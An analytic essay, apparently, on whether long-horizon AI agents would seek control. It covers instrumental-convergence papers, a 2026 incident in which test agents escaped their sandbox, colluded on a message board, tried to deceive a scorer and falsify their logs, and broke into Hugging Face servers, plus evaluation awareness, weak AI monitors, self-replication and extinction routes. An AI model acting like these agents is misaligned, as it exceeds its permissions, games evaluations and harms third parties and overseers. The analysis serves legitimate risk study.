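In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. He starts by separating two claims that people often confuse: that power would be useful to an agent that had it, and that the agent has reason to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

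Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires can be about entire ways the world could be, including what Sia herself does. If Sia faces a single decision between two actions, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are. This holds even if one action is to keep calculating the digits of π and the other is to take humanity's resources, because Sia may dislike interrupting the calculation.

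When Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions, Gallow does find that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, or that give her more choices later. He finds no tendency towards survival, resources or better technology as such. Leaving less to chance could even favour shutdown, since the world may be more predictable without a new and disruptive agent in it.

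Gallow's result is consistent with the three quarters in the shutdown example, because the agent in that example makes a further choice after staying on, so the tendency towards more choices applies. The example also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each option will bring. If the results of its three options are instead so uncertain that each is worth about 0.5 to it on average, while it knows what shutdown would bring, staying on is better only half the time. If it can foresee the results of its own options but not what would follow its shutdown, staying on is better in seven cases out of eight. Options are worth more to an agent that can predict what they lead to, so the strength of premise 4 depends partly on how good the agent is at planning.

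A critic suggested to Gallow that most random agents would take power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what randomly chosen desires would favour in such a case. His reply is fair, since he set out to test a claim rather than refute it, but it leaves open the case that matters most to Cohen.

Another philosopher, Nate Sharadin, argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the usual argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he examines whether existing accounts can support the argument's alarming conclusion. The models used by Turner and Gallow provide such an account for agents that maximise expected value, because they compare the value of each available action. Sharadin's objection is stronger against claims about agents in general, including those that don't fit such a model.

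### When more power is always better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He defines an agent's power by the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computation might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

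Survival usually fits this definition. An agent that survives could always do nothing, and so get roughly the same result as if it had died. Staying alive takes no options away and normally adds some. This answers Gallow if the agent can survive without giving up anything else. But an agent may have to deceive its operators to avoid shutdown, which removes the option of being honest and risks punishment. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve tradeoffs of this kind.

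He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict which it will choose.

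The difficulty largely disappears when power is nearly absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be more predictable in agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. In a world of many competing powers, where trying to dominate is risky and means giving up other things the agent wants, the general argument is little help in predicting what it will do. Premise 4 thus depends partly on premise 5, since an agent has much less reason to seek control if it can't succeed.

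### From some power to power over humanity

According to Tarsney, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show what their authors claim, and in particular that they don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments. But he thinks they contain an important truth, and offers his own results as a more general version of it.

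Wanting some power is also very different from wanting to disempower humanity. In the shutdown example, the agent prefers three end states to one, which does not imply that anyone else loses power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they concede that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Tarsney gives a counterexample in which several people order a pizza together and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings.

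That example works because everyone is willing to give way. When an agent and its operators want different things and neither will give way, the agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if they can't stop it. A misaligned agent is by definition in this position, at least on the point where its goal differs from theirs. But that point may be minor, and an agent can often protect its goal by bargaining with people, persuading them or working around them, without permanently removing their ability to interfere.

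*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about random goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from assumptions about the agent's persistence. It concedes that knowing the direction without the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Many harmless agents would have such an incentive. For example, a delivery robot would do slightly better if nobody could ever stop it, but it might never act on that incentive.

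### How strong the reason is

The size of the incentive can be expressed in a simple comparison. Let *w* be the value to the agent of carrying on with its work, *c* the value of having control, and *f* the value of what it has left if it tries to take control and fails. The agent gains from trying only if its chance of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{w - f}{c - f}$$

Suppose first that failure means shutdown, so *f* is zero. An agent with a limited task and a 99% chance of completing it might raise that chance to 99.9% by taking control. It would gain from trying only if its chance of taking control successfully were above about 99.1%. An agent that wants as much of something as possible could value control a thousand times as much as its present work, and would then gain from trying if its chance of success were above 0.1%. How open-ended a goal is can therefore matter far more than whether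 it is strange or malicious.

An agent with a short horizon can lack a reason to seek control even if its goal is open-ended. With a delay of 100 steps, the agent that values control a thousand times more than its work would not gain from trying at γ = 0.9, even if success were certain. At γ = 0.99, it would gain from trying even if its chance of success were only about 0.3%.

A limited goal doesn't stop an agent from taking control once the attempt carries almost no risk. An agent that expects to complete its task 99% of the time still does better by taking control if it is 99.5% sure of success. Cohen describes such a case, in which an agent far ahead of everyone else keeps removing ever smaller threats to its reward. The agent would hold back only if it had a reason that doesn't depend on the result, such as an aversion to taking control. Tarsney notes that if people know nothing about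 an agent's basic preferences, they have no more reason to expect such an aversion than an attraction to power. But developers can influence those preferences, so it would matter a great deal whether they succeeded in training this aversion.

Small bids for control differ from takeover attempts because the agent often loses little if it fails. Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.90 from its task, 0.95 if it obtains wider permissions, and 0.89 if it tries to obtain them and its operators refuse. It should expect to gain from trying if its chance of success is above about 17%. If failure instead led to shutdown, with a value of 0, it would need a chance of about 95%. Agents with ordinary goals could therefore have good reason to work around a restriction or gather spare resources long before they had reason to attempt a takeover.

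## Do agents given long tasks act against human control, and would tests show it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the causes and its response, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

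The incident is relevant to premises 3 and 4, about misaligned long-term goals and how such goals give an agent reason to seek control, and to premise 6, about tests and oversight.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task specifies one vulnerability, and the agent must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

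Many of the tasks have no legitimate solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they later set up, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

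As in the earlier takeover example, an agent has more reason to break the rules when honest work brings less reward. An agent given an impossible task loses nothing by cheating if getting caught is no worse for the agent than failing.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This is direct evidence that inference-time computation can increase unauthorised behaviour as well as ability. Longer reasoning may have this effect partly because it gives an agent more chances to find the board and to conclude that its task is hopeless.

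### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents shared a service for installing software. On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on that service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had learned from one another.

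In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a clean copy and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. One with an impossible task asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined it. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched eventually took part. One agent's discovery could reach all the others on the board, so these runs, unlike those in the earlier formula, were not independent.

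Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next several days trying to deceive the scorer about this, although OpenAI's version didn't check it.

The agents divided this work into large projects. Some tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a risky step so that they wouldn't interfere with one another.

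The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords and keys on the public internet, and on 11 July others used weaknesses in the company's systems to run their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

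Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

### What the agents wanted

METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

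| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR's account seems better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the agents wanted a passing mark.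 Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. One attacking agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to data, a second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied.

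These refusals show that training had made the agents somewhat averse to causing harm, but inconsistently. The agents that wouldn't send an email were communicating through a channel they weren't supposed to use, and at least one of them was using a computer that agents had broken into. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. It searched all the transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent tried to.

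### Short-lived agents with a shared aim

The agents' goal was misaligned in a plain sense, since OpenAI wanted to measure their skill and they were trying to be marked as having passed. Premise 3 also requires such a goal to be long-term. This one extended over days, and often beyond the agent's own run. For example, the agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main organiser of the attempts to trick the scorer.

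Some agents gave up their chance of passing. Several experiments could succeed only if an agent risked crashing its environment or ending its run early, and recruiters on the board looked for volunteers. One agent received permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another, which still had a very large budget, worried about wasting it and then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

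This behavior is not necessarily reassuring, even though it is the opposite of the self-preservation predicted in many arguments about power-seeking. An agent has reason to survive only if survival helps it achieve a goal. These agents expected others to carry on the same work, so ending one run did little to set back the shared project. Keeping each run short may therefore fail to limit an agent's ambitions, because a run could end on schedule while its aim passes to the next agent through a file.

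The agents did seek power in the sense that premise 4 describes. Two thirds of the classified agents gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason for joining, often without a clear idea of how these would help. METR paraphrases one agent as thinking that general-purpose capabilities could be useful to its peers. They valued access because it might help with many later steps, much as the theory predicts.

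The agents also gained lasting access. Before the attack, an agent created a permanent account on the software service. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI attributes the models' actions to their attempts to solve the evaluations, and neither investigation reports a plan to keep control of OpenAI, Hugging Face or anything else after the tests. METR wasn't asked to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

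### What training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

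The agents' behavior gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether reward becomes the goal. They treated the assignment as a question about what the scorer would detect, like an agent that has learned to care about the camera instead of the box, which is close to what Michael Cohen predicted. But an agent that cared only about its own reward would have little reason to share its discoveries, and these agents shared theirs freely, mostly with no clear benefit to themselves. That looks more like a habit acquired in training, where OpenAI had taught the model to collaborate, though the agents broke into other people's servers either way.

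OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. But people often ask agents to do things that can't be done, and the trouble had begun in May with ordinary-looking tasks, such as a spreadsheet whose links the agent couldn't open. The conditions that seem unusual are the number of agents, the time they had and the absence of safeguards.

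In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers use. These safeguards reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. That would be a large improvement against separate break-ins, but the protection is less certain when one agent can publish a working method and hundreds of others can copy it.

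Other developers' models have behaved in similar ways. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests, or about 8% of runs. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These cases make it hard to blame the behaviour on one faulty model. But they are limited evidence, because in cyber tests the agent's job is to break into things. An agent that goes too far when asked to hack may be less likely to do so when asked to prepare accounts, though OpenAI's spreadsheet case is a reason not to assume this.

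### Consistent errors and random ones

An agent that occasionally does something wild is dangerous in a different way from one that keeps working towards the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

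Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 3 cm to the right of the target's centre, with a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, and variance makes up 10% of it. This archer seems to be aiming at the wrong spot. A second archer averages only 1 cm off but has a variance of 9, so the error is still 1² + 9 = 10, but variance makes up 90% of it. This archer is aiming at nearly the right spot but keeps missing.

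Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt at a safety question about disconnection. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

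Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. To allow for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more inconsistent but about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* replies that the questions may still explain this result. A short argument might make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a longer one can be made to support several. Any reasoner would then show the same pattern, and the experiment can't rule this out.

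Giving the model a larger reasoning budget is the more relevant test for a claim about inference-time computation. This slightly reduced the incoherence of every model except Sonnet 4. Errors therefore tend to be less consistent when an attempt happens to run long, but there is no good evidence that allowing more reasoning causes the inconsistency.

The effect of model size was also mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the models seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

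In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer who posts as RobertM objected that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. For example, suppose the second archer improves until the arrows' average position is 0.1 cm from the centre and their variance is 0.09. The error has fallen from 10 to 0.1, but variance still accounts for 90% of it. By this measure the archer is as incoherent as before, yet almost every arrow now hits the centre. A very capable agent could likewise have a high incoherence score and hardly ever fail.

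In the discussion below that post, members of the research team accepted that the word had misled people and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and they revised their blog post. They stood by the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors, and argued that a model is safer if its copies make different mistakes than if they all make the same one. This is a fair point about takeovers, which would need many steps, and perhaps many copies, to work towards one result.

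The paper's own results suggest a limit to that reassurance. Averaging several attempts at a question divides the variance by the number of attempts but doesn't change the bias. If the second archer's original shots were averaged in groups of nine, the error would fall from 10 to 2, and variance would make up half of it instead of 90%. An agent that uses extra computation to check and combine its attempts would therefore remove mostly random mistakes. Hägele and colleagues point out that this works less well in the real world, where an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

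They also assumed that training had rewarded the right thing in their tasks. Where it hasn't, they expect consistent errors to outweigh random ones as models become more capable. The Hugging Face attack fits this description. Agents raised false alarms, crashed their own environments and confidently predicted events that never happened. But nearly all of them pursued the same goal, and when one failed, others continued from its notes, so the random errors made the group less efficient without changing its goal.

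### Why people took so long to notice

METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks and reasoned a great deal about deceiving the scorer, but it found only rare and weak signs that they intended to evade people. Even so, OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they traced its activity to an improvised message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders didn't yet appreciate the board's significance.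 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It did not realise that its own agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, after another alert and a comparison of stolen credentials. That was nine days after the main intrusion began and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff had first seen the message board.

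OpenAI contained the agents quickly once it knew. On 20 July, its staff stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut the research environment's access to the internet. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family, although they found one more version running on 29 July. Although people had failed to recognise that they needed to stop these agents, they were still able to, so this was not a loss of control in the full sense.

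This is evidence both for and against premise 6. The overseers misread the warning signs, but the signs were visible, and a company that reacted to them earlier could have prevented the attack. However, these agents were not trying to hide from people and had no reason to wait. An agent that hid its intentions and waited would have given its overseers fewer warning signs.

### AI systems as watchers

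Several hopeful accounts of AI safety, including Boaz Barak's, rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The incident offers some evidence on how well this works. OpenAI has an "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI ran this system on some of the recorded attacks, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Staff might not have acted on the warnings, depending partly on how many harmless actions the system also flags, and they had already set aside an accurate alert in June.

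The agents were very poor monitors. More than a thousand of them could see the message board, but none alerted a human. Cohen predicted that AI overseers would keep quiet in return for reward, but these agents kept quiet without one. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there. A model assigned to look for misconduct might behave quite differently from one that comes across it while doing another task.

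METR's review of the transcripts is another reason for caution. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that METR didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific lie by Sol but couldn't rule one out.

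### When the agent knows it is a test

Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent will behave well in any test it recognises. The ExploitGym agents knew they were being tested and had read about how the test worked, but they still behaved badly. They were careful only about what they thought the scorer would look at. They kept cheating even though they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions. That expectation led at least a fifth of them to show an interest in falsifying the record, and about 7% altered parts of it, in small trials that METR could easily spot.

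This makes evaluation awareness a more complicated problem than an agent hiding its intentions until release. Testers are much more likely to catch an agent that misjudges what they are measuring than one that judges it correctly.

Models are also becoming better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Suppose a model would overstep its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2% of tests, the rate measured in testing would be 4.9%. If it recognised 20.6%, the measured rate would be 4.0%, so most of the problem would still be visible, though a developer might mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. If it recognised 95%, the measured rate would be 0.25%.

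Tests still catch some models. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not stayed reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing worked in this case, but no one can tell how many models have passed because they recognised the test.

Reading an agent's reasoning partly solves this problem. The ExploitGym agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer and seemed unconcerned that anyone might read them. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, which leaves them little incentive to disguise it. OpenAI now plans to monitor such reasoning more closely, but it has also said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. METR could tell that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting control largely because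 they had written down their aims. If a later model's reasoning were unreadable, investigators would have to infer its aim from the break-in alone, which would be difficult because many of the steps would serve either aim.

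## Would a loss of control be global and irreversible?

OpenAI regained control of its agents within days of realising that they had broken into Hugging Face, and both companies were still there to repair the damage. Premise 7 is that a future loss of control would leave nobody able to regain control and repair the damage. Everyone might be dead, any survivors might never be able to rebuild, or AI might hold power that people couldn't take back.

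### Killing everyone

In 2025 a small team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone by these means, not whether it would try.

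"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report, concludes that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat, but the last survivors would be very hard to reach. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The disease would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves.

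Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could. To produce that much over ten years, an AI would have to arrange the production of tens of megatons a year without international monitors noticing. Production on that scale would be hard to hide because it would require so much industry.

The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

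The last requirement may be the hardest to meet at present, because people run the power stations, repair the computers and make the chips. More robots would make it easier to meet, and RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But a robot that can move boxes in a warehouse can't necessarily keep a chip factory running. An agent that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon shut down.

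Killing everyone also requires a lot of long-term planning. An agent could start a disaster quickly, but it would have to prepare in secret beforehand and pursue the survivors for years afterwards.

The RAND study, as quoted by The Sociable, found extinction implausible in these scenarios unless someone "was intentionally seeking that outcome". Cohen's argument, in which people starve because an agent takes the energy they need to grow food, need not conflict with this finding. His agent has already taken control by then, and none of the three scenarios covers that case. According to the study, an AI could also combine several methods, which would make extinction more likely.

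In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that an AI much cleverer than the researchers wouldn't have to choose from their three methods. That's true, but we can't assess a method until someone describes it, and a commenter on the reply asked for a concrete example.

The Observatory's other, better objection is that an agent that wants control doesn't have to kill everyone first. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI held power, it could cause extinction slowly, by whatever means it chose.

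The Dutch example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but the German army was already there and able to occupy it. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots or people willing to enforce its orders. The occupation also ended after five years, because foreign armies defeated Germany. An AI that controlled only one country could be defeated in the same way. Global control is more likely to be permanent because the AI would have no outside enemy.

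### Destroying the capacity to rebuild

An agent might cause a collapse much faster than it could kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a local failure could spread. Telephones and computer networks need electricity, deliveries of food and medicine need communications, and hospitals need deliveries. If the communications failure delays the engineers trying to restore power, each problem prolongs the other. A country may still have the equipment and experts to recover, but no way to get them to the right places.

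Backups give less protection if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in about one emergency in a million. If all three rely on one telephone network that has a 1% chance of being down, they will fail together in at least one emergency in a hundred.

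This kind of attack requires speed and access to important systems, but little long-term planning. In a fragile enough network, one action could start a series of failures that would continue after someone switched the agent off. Few people would need to help the agent or keep its secrets.

It's much harder to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Survivors would have tools, books, farmland and the remains of many machines. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society that hasn't recovered after a century may still recover later, so a long collapse isn't evidence of an irreversible one. Something would have to keep preventing recovery, such as lasting environmental damage or an agent that stayed active and attacked each attempt to rebuild. That agent would have to survive the loss of the power grid and factories it had wrecked. A fast attack on infrastructure could kill enormous numbers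 of people, but it might also destroy what the agent would need to stop survivors from rebuilding.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for any of this, but they do show how the probabilities fit together. If *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *E* is any of the permanent outcomes, then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance that humanity never recovers if one happens. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance of losing control permanently without any catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5%. Stockpiles and emergency plans could halve the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe, but the total would still be 2.25%, because most of the risk in this example comes from losing control without an emergency.

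### Control that people cannot take back

People can usually stop a computer program by switching off the machine it runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this works if people notice the danger in time, know which machines to switch off, and can do so without causing something worse. Knowing which machines to switch off is hard when an agent has copies in several countries. Avoiding something worse becomes harder as people depend more on AI, since a government might hesitate to shut down a system that also ran its hospitals and payments.

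An agent that wanted to survive a shutdown would probably have to copy itself. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AISI, tests whether models can obtain money and computers, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a protected system, start copies elsewhere, and keep them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions, it scored above 50% on only nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

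Later in 2025, AISI reported that two leading models had succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models in 2023. It still thought that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted. Success rates on separate tasks overstate how often a model could do all of them in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's tests also had no defenders trying to find the copies.

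But these results come from models that are now old, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face have since used some of the same skills on real systems.

How hard it would be to remove such an agent depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose the number of copies doubles in each period, and defenders then remove a fraction *f* of them:

$$N_{t+1} = 2(1-f)\,N_t$$

The number of copies falls only if defenders remove more than half of them in each doubling period. If defenders destroyed 99.9% of a million copies and then stopped looking, the remaining 1,000 would be back to a million after ten doublings.

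Whether defenders can eliminate a self-copying agent depends heavily on how fast it doubles. If copies double every day and defenders remove 5% a day, the number of copies still grows by 90% a day. If copies double once a month, the same effort removes nearly 80% of them in that time, and the agent dies out. Hardware requirements make slow growth more likely. One copy of a leading model needs several expensive chips, most such chips are in data centres, and their owners would probably notice unauthorised use. A smaller model could spread more easily but would be less capable.

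Holding power over people would also require much more than surviving. Computer viruses have lasted for years on neglected machines without gaining such power. An agent would have to control something people couldn't do without or couldn't resist, such as weapons, money or essential services. It could gain access to some of these quickly. Keeping them for decades would require it to handle rebellions, rival AI systems and broken equipment, although it could respond to each problem as it arose without foreseeing them all.

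### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of the work, that need weakens. A company that replaces its staff may earn more, use some of the money to influence politicians, and get rules that let it replace more staff. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each decision can be reasonable.

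Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Some get little of their revenue from taxing ordinary people and give those people little say in government. But Norway has a lot of oil and is a democracy, so people can keep political power after they lose economic importance, at least if they have strong institutions beforehand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, bankruptcies or a change of government, and any of these could slow AI development or give people a reason to take decisions back. A gradual process also gives people time to notice that they are losing power.

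Whether the loss would be permanent is again the harder question. People forget how to do work that machines do for them, but they can learn it again. The loss would be irreversible only if something prevented them from trying to relearn it. Competition could do this, if any country that gave up AI would quickly fall behind its rivals. So could an army or police force made up of machines, because machines might obey orders to fire on a crowd that human soldiers sometimes refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a useful test, which is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice and not just on paper. A government would fail this test if it still had the legal right to switch off its AI tax system but no longer had anyone who could collect taxes.

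Kulveit and colleagues' case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on agents with long-term goals, so it gives little support to the claim that long-term planners could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. If humanity lost control in the way they describe, banning such planners might not have prevented it.

### What people could do to stop an agent

Premise 5 is that agents could win even against people who have AI of their own. Barak answers that defenders with much more computing power should be able to keep order. But computing power helps only if defenders use it before the attack. In software security, for example, AI systems can find and repair weaknesses in programs, but an attacker needs only one that the defenders have missed. It is therefore important to separate computer systems from one another, so that one weakness doesn't let the attacker into all of them.

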